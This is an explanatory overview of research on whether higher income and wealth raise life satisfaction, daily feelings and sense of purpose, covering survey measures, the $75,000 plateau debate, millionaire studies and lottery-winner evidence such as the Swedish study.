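# Does more wealth raise well-being? Income, fixed incomes, time and the distribution of AI wealth

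## What do researchers measure when they measure well-being, income and time?

Researchers who study money and well-being ask whether people with more income or wealth judge their lives to be better, feel better from day to day, or find more meaning in what they do. Economists have used survey answers about happiness since the early 1970s, and most rich countries now collect them as official statistics. Richer people report somewhat higher well-being on average. Researchers still dispute how much of that gap money causes, how long a gain in well-being lasts, and whether it persists when everyone else gets richer too.

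Two workers, one earning $20,000 a year and the other $200,000, each get a raise of $5,000 a year. A researcher's conclusions about who gains more, in what sense, and whether the gain lasts five years depend a good deal on what the survey asks the workers, how the researcher counts the money, and which people the researcher compares.

### Three kinds of well-being

Well-being here means how well people say their lives are going. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, splits it into life evaluation, feelings, and a sense of meaning.

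Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The words "these days" are meant to prompt a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. The OECD recommends this question for surveys that have room for only one question on well-being.

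Experienced well-being is how a person feels from moment to moment, and the best way to measure it is to ask people as they go about their day. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Killingsworth sent signals to people's phones at random moments of their waking day and asked, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, who were not a representative sample.

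Most surveys cannot do that, so they ask how people felt yesterday. People may misremember, and yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, which is why the OECD advises against such questions in samples of fewer than 2,000. The answer format also matters, and some large surveys have allowed only yes or no. In two such studies, Killingsworth points out, more than 70% of the poorest respondents' answers about positive feelings were already at the top of the scale, so a richer person who felt even better could not report it.

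The third kind is purpose, the sense that one's life or activities are meaningful, which researchers call eudaimonic well-being. The OECD asks people to rate, again from 0 to 10, the extent to which they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". It warns translators not to turn this into a question about whether life is worth living.

The three measures don't always move together. Someone who swaps a pleasant job for a better-paid one with a long commute might report higher life satisfaction but feel worse day to day, with no change in their sense of purpose. Whether money makes people happier therefore depends on which measure is used.

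### The Cantril ladder and its critics

Much of the worldwide evidence comes from a differently worded question. The polling company Gallup asks people in more than 150 countries to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and respondents say which step they are on. The social researcher Hadley Cantril published the question in 1965. Researchers treat it as a measure of life satisfaction, although it mentions neither satisfaction nor happiness.

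A ladder is also a natural picture of a social hierarchy. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested whether this image affects what people think about when they answer the question. They randomly gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of it, then asked what the top of the scale meant to them and which level they would like to be at. With the original wording, 17.3% of the words in people's answers were about power or money. Removing the ladder cut that share by more than a third, and removing "bottom" and "top" as well cut it by more than half. People who saw the ladder also chose a lower level, averaging 8.4 compared with 8.9 without it. People who didn't see the ladder still mentioned money, but more as security and comfort than as being rich.

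Even under the original wording, most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, and the participants all came from one country. Ladder scores did follow people's sense of their own social rank more closely than scores without the ladder (a coefficient of 0.54 against 0.43), but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be chance. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that ladder data somewhat overstate the link between income and well-being. Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, accept that the ladder is more strongly related to income than life satisfaction is when comparing people at a single time, but they find that the two questions give similar results on changes over time and on differences between groups.

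Country rankings can change with the question asked. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the life satisfaction and ladder questions across several surveys. In Gallup's own data the two rankings nearly agree, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the Global Flourishing Study, a 2023 survey of 22 countries, the correlation is below 0.6, and Egypt ranks near the top on life satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder. The relations between life circumstances and well-being look steadier than the rankings, so ladder scores are weak evidence that one country is happier than another but better evidence of how well-being varies with income.

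Researchers using any of these scales also assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran experiments on how people use such scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then re-ran the analyses of 73 published well-being papers and found that about a quarter of the estimates could change sign under a plausible stretching of the scale. The signs for income and unemployment held up fairly well, but the ratio of the two estimates did not, so there is little reason to trust a claim that losing a job hurts as much as losing a particular sum of money.

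A well-being score of 7 today may not mean what a 7 meant twenty years ago. If people's idea of a good life rises along with their living standards, the same score describes a better life than before. Researchers call this rescaling, and it matters most for long-run trends.

### Income, wealth and time

Income is the money a person receives over a period, usually a year, while wealth is the value of what they own at a given moment, minus what they owe. A surgeon with student debts can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retiree with a paid-off house may have a low income and substantial wealth. Surveys of well-being usually ask about household income, so there is much more evidence on income than on wealth.

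One can roughly convert between wealth and income. Someone whose $500,000 in savings earns 4% a year can spend $20,000 a year without reducing the savings. Researchers similarly convert lottery prizes into an equivalent yearly income so they can compare them with raises. The conversion leaves out some benefits of wealth, such as having something to fall back on, which may be valuable even if the owner never draws on it.

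A fixed income here means a regular payment of a set amount that does not depend on hours worked, such as a pension, an annuity or a basic income. (In finance, the term refers to bonds.) The measure that matters is real income, meaning what the money can buy. If prices rise by 3% a year, a payment that never changes loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years. Many pensions rise with prices for this reason.

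A fixed income also differs from a wage in that it requires no hours of work. Researchers measure how people spend their time with diaries that record what they did, when, where and with whom, and some diaries also record how they felt. The OECD has a question on how satisfied people are with the amount of time they have for things they like doing. Killingsworth asked, "Do you have too little time to do what you're currently doing?", and people with higher incomes were more likely to say yes. Economists can also value time by how much money a person would give up for an extra hour.

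### Why researchers use the logarithm of income

Average well-being rises steeply with income in dollars at first, then more and more gradually. When it is plotted against the logarithm of income, the line is close to straight. Equal steps in the logarithm are equal percentage changes in income, so a 10% raise goes with about the same gain in well-being for a cleaner as for a banker. Layard and De Neve's textbook chapter *Income* (2023) compares this to how people perceive light and sound, where the change they notice depends on the proportion rather than the absolute amount.

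The best recent worldwide figure comes from Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, who used Gallup answers from over 1.5 million people between 2009 and 2019. Other things equal, one unit of log income goes with 0.4 points on the ladder. A unit is a large step, since it means multiplying income by about 2.7. Doubling is easier to picture. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so doubling an income goes with

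0.4 × 0.693 ≈ 0.28 points.

That holds for a doubling from $20,000 to $40,000 and for one from $200,000 to $400,000, though the first takes an extra $20,000 and the second an extra $200,000. The value of one extra dollar is 0.4 divided by income, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $200,000.

The worker whose income rises from $20,000 to $25,000 gains 0.4 × ln(1.25), or about 0.09 points. The worker whose income rises from $200,000 to $205,000 gains 0.4 × ln(1.025), or about 0.01 points. The same raise increases well-being about nine times as much for the poorer worker, though both gains are small.

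The curve is an approximation. In a simple version without controls, Oparina and colleagues found that it matched the averages well for the poorer three-quarters of the world's respondents, those with up to about $11,500 a year after adjustment for household size and local prices. Above that, most people reported higher well-being than the curve predicts. An American living alone on $20,000 is in that richer quarter. The curve's shape also depends on the assumption that all steps on the well-being scale are equal. If people need a bigger improvement to move from 8 to 9 than from 3 to 4, some of the flattening comes from how they use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found mild departures from equal steps, which suggests that the curve needs adjusting but still broadly holds.

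### How large is a large effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. On the ladder, the world average is 5.5 and the SD is about 2.4, so if the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people answer between 3.1 and 7.9. A gain of 0.28 points from doubling one's income is about 0.12 SD. In high-income countries, where the SD is only 1.94, the same gain is 0.14 SD. An effect can look bigger in SDs just because the people in the study vary less in their answers.

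Income explains only a small share of the variation in life satisfaction between people. Layard and De Neve calculate this share for the United States, where one unit of log income is associated with 0.31 points of life satisfaction, and the standard deviations are 0.82 for log income and 1.55 for life satisfaction. Multiplying 0.31 by 0.82 and dividing by 1.55 gives 0.16. Squaring that gives the share, about 2.6%.

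The figures for feelings are even smaller. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) put the gap in typical happiness between households on $15,000 and on $250,000 at about five points out of 100, but they note that most things have small effects on this kind of measure. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had earlier analysed a daily Gallup survey of Americans and found that a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend, twice as much as being married, and less than a third as much as a headache.

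### Three kinds of study

The simplest way to study income is to compare richer and poorer people at one time. The 0.4 comes from this kind of comparison. It may overstate the effect of money, because well-being also affects income. Happier adolescents go on to earn more, even compared with their own siblings. Good health can also raise both income and well-being. Statistical controls only partly help, since holding health constant also excludes any well-being people gained by spending money on their health. Partly for these reasons, Layard and De Neve prefer a working figure of 0.3, which means that doubling income raises well-being by about 0.2 points.

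Following the same people from year to year removes the effect of stable traits, such as a sunny temperament. The estimates then fall to between 0.04 and 0.08 in Britain, Germany and Australia. Layard and De Neve would mostly disregard these lower estimates because people misreport their incomes, the errors are large relative to the small changes in income over a single year, and the benefits may not arrive in the same year as the money.

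Researchers use trends over time in whole countries to study what happens when nearly everyone gets richer together. If people care about how their income compares with their neighbours', a raise that everyone gets can improve a worker's well-being less than a raise the worker gets alone. National trends underlie the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier at a given time but that happiness does not rise faster where long-run economic growth is faster. Researchers need decades of data to separate long-run trends from the rise and fall of happiness in booms and slumps, but much besides income also changes over decades.

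In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the money, so later differences between the groups come from the payment rather than from the kind of people who received it. Lotteries work in much the same way among people who buy tickets. A trial could show whether an extra $5,000 a year raised the poorer worker's life satisfaction and, if researchers kept surveying participants, whether the increase lasted five years. But it could not show what would happen if every worker in the country got the same raise, because in a typical trial almost no one around the recipients gets the extra money.

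## Are richer people happier, and does the difference stop at some income?

On average, richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people, and several of the largest studies find no income above which satisfaction stops rising. Whether richer people also feel better from day to day is harder to settle. For about a decade, the best-known answer was that day-to-day feelings improve with income, but only up to $75,000 a year.

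### The $75,000 plateau

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey that reached about 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents said yes or no when asked whether they had felt particular emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into a score for good feelings, and worry and sadness into a score for bad ones. Respondents also placed themselves on the Cantril ladder.

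The evidence for a plateau, which economists call satiation, comes from the three highest income groups. People in households on $90,000 to $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher on the ladder than those on $60,000 to $90,000. They were also slightly more likely to report good feelings (by 0.8 percentage points) and less likely to report bad ones (by 1.3 points). People above $120,000 scored another 0.23 points higher on the ladder, but their feelings did not differ significantly from those of the group just below them, even though the two groups included more than 110,000 people.

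The $75,000 threshold is the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 income bracket. Killingsworth and colleagues later pointed out that the data support only a threshold at or below $90,000.

At lower incomes, money helped people cope with bad luck. In households with less than $1,000 a month, 38% of people without a headache reported sadness and worry, compared with 70% of those with one. In households with at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 19% and 38%. Kahneman and Deaton suggested that people above the threshold could already afford what matters most to daily feelings, such as time with people they like, relief from pain, and leisure.

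In 2021, Killingsworth reached a different conclusion using his 1.7 million phone reports from employed American adults. He measured the slope separately for household incomes below and above $80,000. In both ranges, experienced well-being was about 0.11 SD higher for each unit of log income, or about 0.08 SD for each doubling of income. Life satisfaction also kept rising with income. Extra income was linked more to fewer bad feelings below $80,000 and more to good feelings above it.

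Killingsworth's participants were volunteers, so they may not represent the general population. He argues that life satisfaction rose with income in his sample as it does in representative ones, and that the spread of incomes closely matched the census. These similarities are reassuring, but they don't prove that the volunteers' feelings varied with income in the same way as everyone else's.

### How the two sides reconciled their results

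Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They suspected that the plateau existed only among an unhappy minority, which an average could hide. They therefore ranked people by happiness within each income group and compared people of the same rank across groups. A person at the 15th percentile, for example, is happier than 15% of people with a similar income. The researchers measured how much happiness at each rank changed from one income group to the next, below and above $100,000, roughly the 2010 threshold adjusted for inflation.

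The table shows the gain, in points out of 100, that goes with a doubling of income, calculated from the slopes that Killingsworth and colleagues found.

| Position in the happiness ranking | Gain per doubling, up to $100,000 | Gain per doubling, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 20th | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
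| 30th | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 35th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The plateau appears among the least happy 15 to 20% of people and starts at about $100,000. From the 25th percentile of happiness upwards, happiness keeps rising with income. Among the happiest people, it rises faster above $100,000, although the evidence for this is weaker because the change in slope is statistically significant at the 85th percentile but not at the 70th. These opposite changes in slope partly cancel out, which helps explain why Killingsworth's averages fell on such a straight line.

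Kahneman and Deaton missed the rise among happier people because their yes-or-no questions left little room for higher scores. In the high-income groups, the average score for good feelings was already 89% of the maximum. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test, which can't rank healthy people by intelligence because most of them pass it easily. In effect, Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness in 2010, and they correctly found that it stops falling at some income. The remaining misery among well-paid people may come from causes such as bereavement, heartbreak and clinical depression, which a higher income does little to relieve.

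This settles most of the original dispute, but the researchers chose the $100,000 break in advance. Bennedsen (2024), in *Evidence for well-being plateauing around $200,000 per year*, instead estimated the break from the data and found that average well-being levels off somewhere between $175,000 and $250,000. Only about 9% of the sample, or some 3,000 people, had household incomes above $200,000, and well-being rises only slightly with income even where the data are plentiful. This makes it hard to distinguish a plateau from a slow rise, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing a firm conclusion.

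### Time diaries show almost no difference in happiness

Time-use diaries, a third way of measuring feelings, give a less favourable result for money. Kudrna and Kushlev (2022), in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, reanalysed diaries from 33,976 Americans and 6,766 Germans in surveys designed to be nationally representative. People rated from 0 to 6 how happy they were during three randomly chosen activities of the previous day.

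Kudrna and Kushlev fitted a single line through the American data and found that each unit of log income went with a change of −0.03 points, with a margin of error from −0.05 to just above zero. That margin is too narrow for noise in the diaries to explain the lack of a substantial relationship. The German diaries showed no substantial relationship either, nor did a small German sample of 249 people who answered on their phones during the day.

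Kudrna and Kushlev then treated each income bracket as a separate group and found some differences. Americans on $35,000 to $40,000 were 0.16 points happier than those on $150,000 or more. In Germany, people on roughly €14,000 to €18,000 were happier than some groups both above and below them. These peaks are weak evidence, because sixteen income groups allow 120 pairwise comparisons and some will look striking by chance. They conclude that there is very little evidence of any relationship, and that if there is one, richer people may be slightly less happy.

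The diary results may differ from Killingsworth's phone results because the questions were worded differently. In the diaries, people rated how "happy" they felt, whereas Killingsworth asked how good or bad they felt, and his five specific positive feelings were confident, good, inspired, interested and proud. A well-paid lawyer could feel more confident and interested than a shop assistant without feeling any happier. Kudrna and Kushlev cite earlier analyses of the same American and German surveys, which also found that richer people were less often sad but no happier. That would fit with money doing more to prevent bad feelings than to create happiness in the narrow sense. Differences in who took part could also matter, though Killingsworth's restriction to employed people doesn't explain the gap, because well-being still rose with income when he included everyone. Nobody has yet used both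 methods on the same people in a study large enough to settle the question.

### Why the statistical model matters

Some early claims that well-being stops rising above a certain income came from a quick look at graphs of well-being against income in dollars. These graphs look nearly flat at high incomes even where well-being rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income.

When a model allows the line to bend and few people in the sample are rich, the estimated slope beyond the bend will be imprecise. The researcher may be unable to rule out a slope of zero, but that doesn't show that the slope is zero. Kudrna and Kushlev describe a case in which the choice of model reversed the result. One team fitted a bending line to Gallup's worldwide data and found that life evaluation stopped rising at some income, and in places fell. Other researchers fitted a flexible smooth curve to the same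 data and found neither a plateau nor a decline.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested satiation more systematically. They distinguished the strong claim that income has no relation to well-being above some threshold from the weak claim that the relation is shallower there. Earlier writers had proposed thresholds between $8,000 and $25,000 in average national income per person, so Stevenson and Wolfers tried several in that range.

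Stevenson and Wolfers used Gallup data from 155 countries, with over 95% of the world's population, to compare countries with national income below and above $15,000 per person. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Each additional unit of log income was associated with ratings 0.25 standard deviations higher among the poorer countries and 0.67 higher among the richer ones. Life satisfaction showed a similar pattern in 86 countries, at 0.36 and 0.72. These data therefore contradict both the claim that the link between income and well-being stops above some income and the claim that it weakens. Smaller surveys gave less precise results, but where the slopes differed clearly, the steeper one was almost always among rich countries. Stevenson and Wolfers found much the same when they compared rich and poor people within countries.

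The country figures can't show what a raise does for one person, though. Denmark differs from Bulgaria in its hospitals, its courts and much else besides average income, and the slope reflects all of those differences. But the figures do rule out the simple claim that people in countries past $15,000 a head have nothing left to gain.

Other work supports the view that the gains from higher income shrink but don't stop. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) finds that the effect of log income on life evaluation is largest at around $665 a year, close to the World Bank's global poverty line, and stays positive at all higher incomes.

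*Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, published by the French statistics office, provides the strongest evidence that life satisfaction stops rising with income. It finds a plateau at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in Britain. In Australia and the United States, life satisfaction keeps rising, but more slowly above €60,000 and €80,000 respectively. Feelings level off more sharply than life satisfaction and, outside the United States, mostly at lower incomes, between €25,000 and €30,000. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stevenson and Wolfers. They may reflect real differences between countries, such as how much people must pay for healthcare themselves, or the method used to detect a bend. Either way, the threshold ranges from €30,000 to €80,000 across these rich countries, so there isn't one income that counts as enough in all of them.

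### Millionaires

Ordinary surveys include very few rich people. Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's participants had household incomes above $500,000, so he has little data to support his straight line beyond that point.

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, used two surveys in 17 countries that a market research firm ran for a large financial institution. In the first, 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million in net wealth rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Average scores across the wealth groups ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97. People with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied than those with less than $3 million, by 0.15 standard deviations. In the second, 2,026 people with at least $1 million rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Only those with $10 million or more were happier than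 the least wealthy group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Both surveys also asked where the wealth had come from. Millionaires who named inheritance or a spouse among their main sources were slightly less happy (by about 0.1 standard deviations) than those who named only earnings, business profits or investments, even at the same level of wealth. The measure is crude, because it counts the sources a person ticked and ignores how much money came from each. Someone who inherited $9 million and saved $1 million would count as half self-made. The gap may also partly reflect differences in temperament between people who build a business and people who inherit one.

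In the second survey, the researchers asked people how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point. About 37% said that no increase would be enough, while 22% said they would need to double their wealth. When asked how much wealth they would need to reach a perfect 10, about half of those who answered chose five or ten times their current wealth. The answers hardly differed between people with $1 million and people with more than $10 million.

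Killingsworth drew a much bolder conclusion in his self-published paper *Money and Happiness* (2024). It compared the life satisfaction of the 33,000 working Americans in his sample with that of wealthy people from two older studies, about 2,200 by the paper's count. According to Robb Report, those studies were the 2018 research on millionaires and a 1985 survey of people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans. On a 7-point scale, people earning $15,000 to $30,000 averaged just above 4, those earning about $100,000 averaged 4.6, and the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

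That jump is suspiciously large. In these figures, satisfaction rises by about half a point as income rises 4.4-fold, from about $22,500 to $100,000. If each further 4.4-fold rise added another half point, a person on $100,000 would need around $3 million a year to reach the millionaires' average of 5.8. Few of the millionaires had incomes near that. Their median wealth was between $3 million and $7.9 million, which would yield $120,000 to $316,000 a year at a 4% return, and their median personal income was between $100,000 and $150,000.

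Much of the jump probably comes from combining different surveys rather than from satisfaction climbing far more steeply among the rich than among everyone else, because satisfaction barely rises with wealth within the millionaire survey. The groups also differ in more than money. Killingsworth's participants had a median age of 33, and 37% of them were married. The millionaires were mostly middle-aged, 79% were married, and three-quarters lived outside the United States. The Forbes group had only 49 members, each worth more than $125 million. In the original study, they were only somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas.

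Millionaires are probably more satisfied than people on middle incomes, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Neither wealthy group reported their feelings from moment to moment, so there is even less evidence on whether their days are more pleasant.

### Small gaps and wide spreads

Even where happiness rises steadily with income, it varies far more among people with the same income than between the average rich person and the average poor one. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation between log income and experienced well-being is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

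If we compare a random person from a household on $45,000 with one from a household on $137,500, the 25th and 75th percentiles in his sample, the richer person will be happier about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if income and happiness were unrelated. This assumes that happiness follows a bell curve, as it roughly does in these data. For life satisfaction, which has a correlation of 0.17 with income, the figure is about 57. Even with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, the richer person would feel happier only about 59 times in 100.

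A small average difference in happiness can still matter when it affects millions of people. But knowing a stranger's income would help very little in guessing how happy they are.

### Control over one's life

Killingsworth also looked for explanations of the link. He asked people, "To what extent do you feel in control of your life?" Among everyone who answered, a unit of log income went with 0.105 SD of experienced well-being. Among people with the same sense of control, it went with only 0.027. The sense of control therefore accounts statistically for

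(0.105 − 0.027) / 0.105 ≈ 74%

of the link. This makes intuitive sense. Someone with savings can leave a bad boss or replace a broken car without much worry, and gets some of that benefit before spending anything.

Trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38% of the link. The two shares overlap, and so add up to more than 100%, because a person who can't pay the electricity bill is also likely to feel less in control. Richer people were shorter of time, which weakened the link between income and well-being. Among people equally short of time, well-being rose more steeply with income.

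Happiness also rose with income about four times as steeply among people who rated money as important (1 SD above average) as among those who rated it as unimportant (1 SD below). Thinking money important went with lower happiness among low earners and greater happiness among high earners. People who saw money as a sign of success in life were less happy on average, and that belief did not seem to go with greater happiness at any income.

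Some of the 74% could just reflect good mood, because Killingsworth measured both control and happiness by asking the same people how they felt. A cheerful person may feel more in control of a life that is objectively no different.

### Which way does the effect run?

None of these studies shows that money is the cause, because happiness can also lead to higher pay, which economists call reverse causation. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that happier people are more likely to finish college and win promotion. If a cheerful salesman closes more deals, his income and happiness will rise together in the data even if the money does nothing for him. A calm temperament could also raise both income and happiness. Killingsworth found that most of the link remained after he allowed for age, gender, marriage and education, but none of those measures temperament.

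The bias could also run the other way. Kudrna and Kushlev suggest that less happy people may be drawn to higher-paid work. In that case, higher income could make people happier even though the diaries show a flat line. A restless consultant on $200,000 might be no happier than a contented librarian on $50,000, but still happier than she would be on $50,000.

Even if happiness levels off above some income when we compare different people, a raise may still make a person happier. Kahneman and Deaton warned that their results describe differences between people with fairly stable incomes, and that someone who goes from $100,000 to $150,000 may well be pleased. Lotteries make it easier to judge how much happier the money itself makes a person, and for how long.

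## Does a windfall make people happier, and does the gain last?

For decades, psychologists mostly expected a lottery win to raise happiness only briefly. They thought winners would get used to being rich and end up about as happy as before, a process they called hedonic adaptation.

### Why a gain might fade

Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, describes two ways a gain in happiness can fade. People judge their lives against an idea of how life should be, and that idea can rise with their circumstances. A worker whose salary goes from $40,000 to $60,000 may soon regard $60,000 as normal and start wanting what people on $80,000 have. Feelings also respond more to changes than to steady conditions. A new kitchen is exciting for a few weeks, and then its owner stops noticing it. This response to change is useful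 because attention is limited and new things are more likely to need a quick response.

These mechanisms should show up differently in a survey. If a lottery winner has merely stopped noticing her money, her days may feel much as they used to, but she should still rate her life higher when someone asks her to think about it. If her aspirations have risen too, the rating should fall back as well. (Rescaling could also lower the number while leaving her better off.)

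In the 1970s the psychologist Philip Brickman argued that people compare their lives with their own recent past, so any lasting change soon becomes the new standard and stops affecting how happy they are. On this view, only personality makes some people happier than others in the long run. Psychologists called this the hedonic treadmill, because a person on a treadmill runs without moving forward.

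### Twenty-two lottery winners

A small study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, made the treadmill famous. It compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 other people from the same areas, and with 29 people left paralysed by accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the other residents, and they took less pleasure in ordinary events. Brickman and his colleagues had predicted both results, arguing that everyday pleasures seem dull next to the thrill of winning and that winners get used to the new pleasures money buys.

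The paralysed people were less happy than the other residents, though by less than one might expect. An influential 1984 review nevertheless summed up the study as if all three groups were equally happy. Later studies that followed people in Germany and Britain for years found moderate to large falls in life satisfaction after people became disabled, and it recovered little. Many of those people were old and in declining health, so the results may not hold for a young person after an accident.

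The Illinois study had far too few winners, only 22, to show whether a windfall makes people happier. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) converted its result into an effect per $100,000 won, in 2011 dollars, to compare it with their own. The estimate was a gain in happiness of 0.014 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.06. The average Illinois prize was worth $1.18 million, so the true effect on the average winner could have been anything from a loss of 0.4 SD to a gain of 0.7 SD. For comparison, people with twice the income score about 0.12 SD higher on the Cantril ladder.

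The study also could not show adaptation, which is a change over time, because the psychologists questioned each winner only once. They found the comparison group through phone books rather than among lottery players, who may differ from their neighbours. Even the smallest prize was worth $123,000, so the Replication Index chapter's further criticism that the prizes were modest looks mistaken.

### The Swedish lottery study

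Lindqvist and colleagues had far better data. They used Swedish registers to identify people who had won prizes between 1994 and 2011, and the national statistics office surveyed those people in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the win. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, so they couldn't pick the most striking results afterwards.

The researchers compared winners only with people who had had the same chance of winning. In Kombi, a lottery sold by monthly subscription, they matched each winner of at least a million kronor (roughly $145,000) with four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets but had won nothing that month. In Triss, a scratch-card lottery, some winners go on a television show, where a further draw sets the size of their prize. The researchers compared Triss winners who had won the same type of prize in the same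 year under the same prize plan, so only luck determined whether a person won $10,000 or $500,000.

The letter sent with the survey did not mention lotteries, which lowered the risk that people would guess the study's purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The office got answers for 3,362 of the 4,840 cases (69%), and the size of a person's prize did not affect whether they replied. Respondents had won a total of $277 million after tax. Most of their prizes were small, and nearly all of the study's statistical power comes from 415 prizes above $200,000.

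Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 SD. The effects on happiness (0.016 SD) and on an index of mental health (0.013 SD) were smaller, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero.

The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 SD per $100,000, somewhat more than in the whole group. These people may differ from more recent winners in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the gain grows over time. Nobody answered within five years of winning, so life satisfaction could also have jumped in the first year and then fallen most of the way back. But the data don't fit Brickman's claim that people adapt completely.

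### Is 0.037 a lot?

A gain of 0.07 points for $100,000 sounds tiny. But winners tend to spread the money over many years, and $100,000 would pay for about $6,000 a year over 20 years. That is around 13% on top of the typical winner's household income of $47,000. On this basis, Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that one unit of log income raises life satisfaction by 0.377 SD. Doubling a household's income for 20 years would then raise it by

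0.377 × 0.693 ≈ 0.26 SD,

or half a point out of 10. The margin of error is wide, since the effect per $100,000 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.06 SD.

The estimate is about as large as the difference in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people in the same sample. Money therefore seems able to account for the whole difference, at least among these Swedes, which eases the worry that it arises because satisfied people earn more. For happiness and mental health, the effect of winning was only about a third of the difference between richer and poorer people, so most of that difference probably has other causes.

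The results for satisfaction and happiness differed even though people's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.86. Lindqvist suggested, in a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, that people answer the happiness question by how they feel at the moment, and the satisfaction question by whether they have what they think they can demand of life. That would fit the results if winners had stopped noticing their money from day to day but their aspirations had not caught up with it. The survey only partly tests this explanation, because the happiness question began "All things considered", which invites a judgement as well as a feeling, and winners were not asked how they felt at random moments of the day. A small lasting gain in happiness, of up to about 0.04 SD per $100,000, also remains possible.

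Most of the rise in life satisfaction seems to come from winners feeling better about their finances. Holding financial satisfaction constant removed 73% of the effect. Winners were no more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives, homes or neighbourhoods, and perhaps slightly more satisfied with their spare time. They had good reason to feel secure, because most did not squander the money. They cut their working hours a little, spent the prize gradually and often put a good share of it into safe investments.

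The effect did not differ clearly between winners with lower and higher incomes, or between men and women. If money matters more to the poor, poorer winners should have gained more. But the study may have been too small to detect that, and few Swedes are poor by world standards. Lottery players may also differ from other people in ways the registers don't record.

### The lottery studies that disagree

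Estimates from earlier studies ranged from a slight loss to a very large gain. Lindahl (2005) found that lottery winners in Sweden had better mental health, and Gardner and Oswald (2007) found the same in Britain. Apouey and Clark (2015) extended the British work with more data and found gains in life satisfaction and mental health, but only two years after the win. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied a Dutch lottery's effects on winners and their neighbours, and found no significant change in the winners' happiness after six months. Lindqvist and colleagues put all of these results on one scale, and the margins of error in the table follow from the standard errors they give.

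| Study | Winners | Average prize | Outcome | Effect per $100,000, in SD | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickman and colleagues | 22 | $1,182,000 | Happiness | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Lindahl | 626 | $5,600 | Mental health | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Gardner and Oswald | 137 | $8,800 | Mental health | 2.95 | 0.90 to 5.01 |
| Apouey and Clark | 674 | $5,800 | Life satisfaction after two years | 1.37 | 0.54 to 2.20 |
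| Kuhn and colleagues | 223 | $22,500 | Happiness | −0.11 | −0.54 to 0.31 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,589 | $106,000 | Life satisfaction | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The figure of 2.95 is too large to take literally, since it would mean that $100,000 could turn an unusually distressed person into an unusually contented one. Gardner and Oswald's average winner got $8,800, and the figure scales up the effect of such prizes by assuming that every dollar does the same amount of good. Diminishing returns must explain part of the gap with the Swedish results, but Lindqvist and colleagues found too little evidence of diminishing returns in their own data for this to explain most of the gap.

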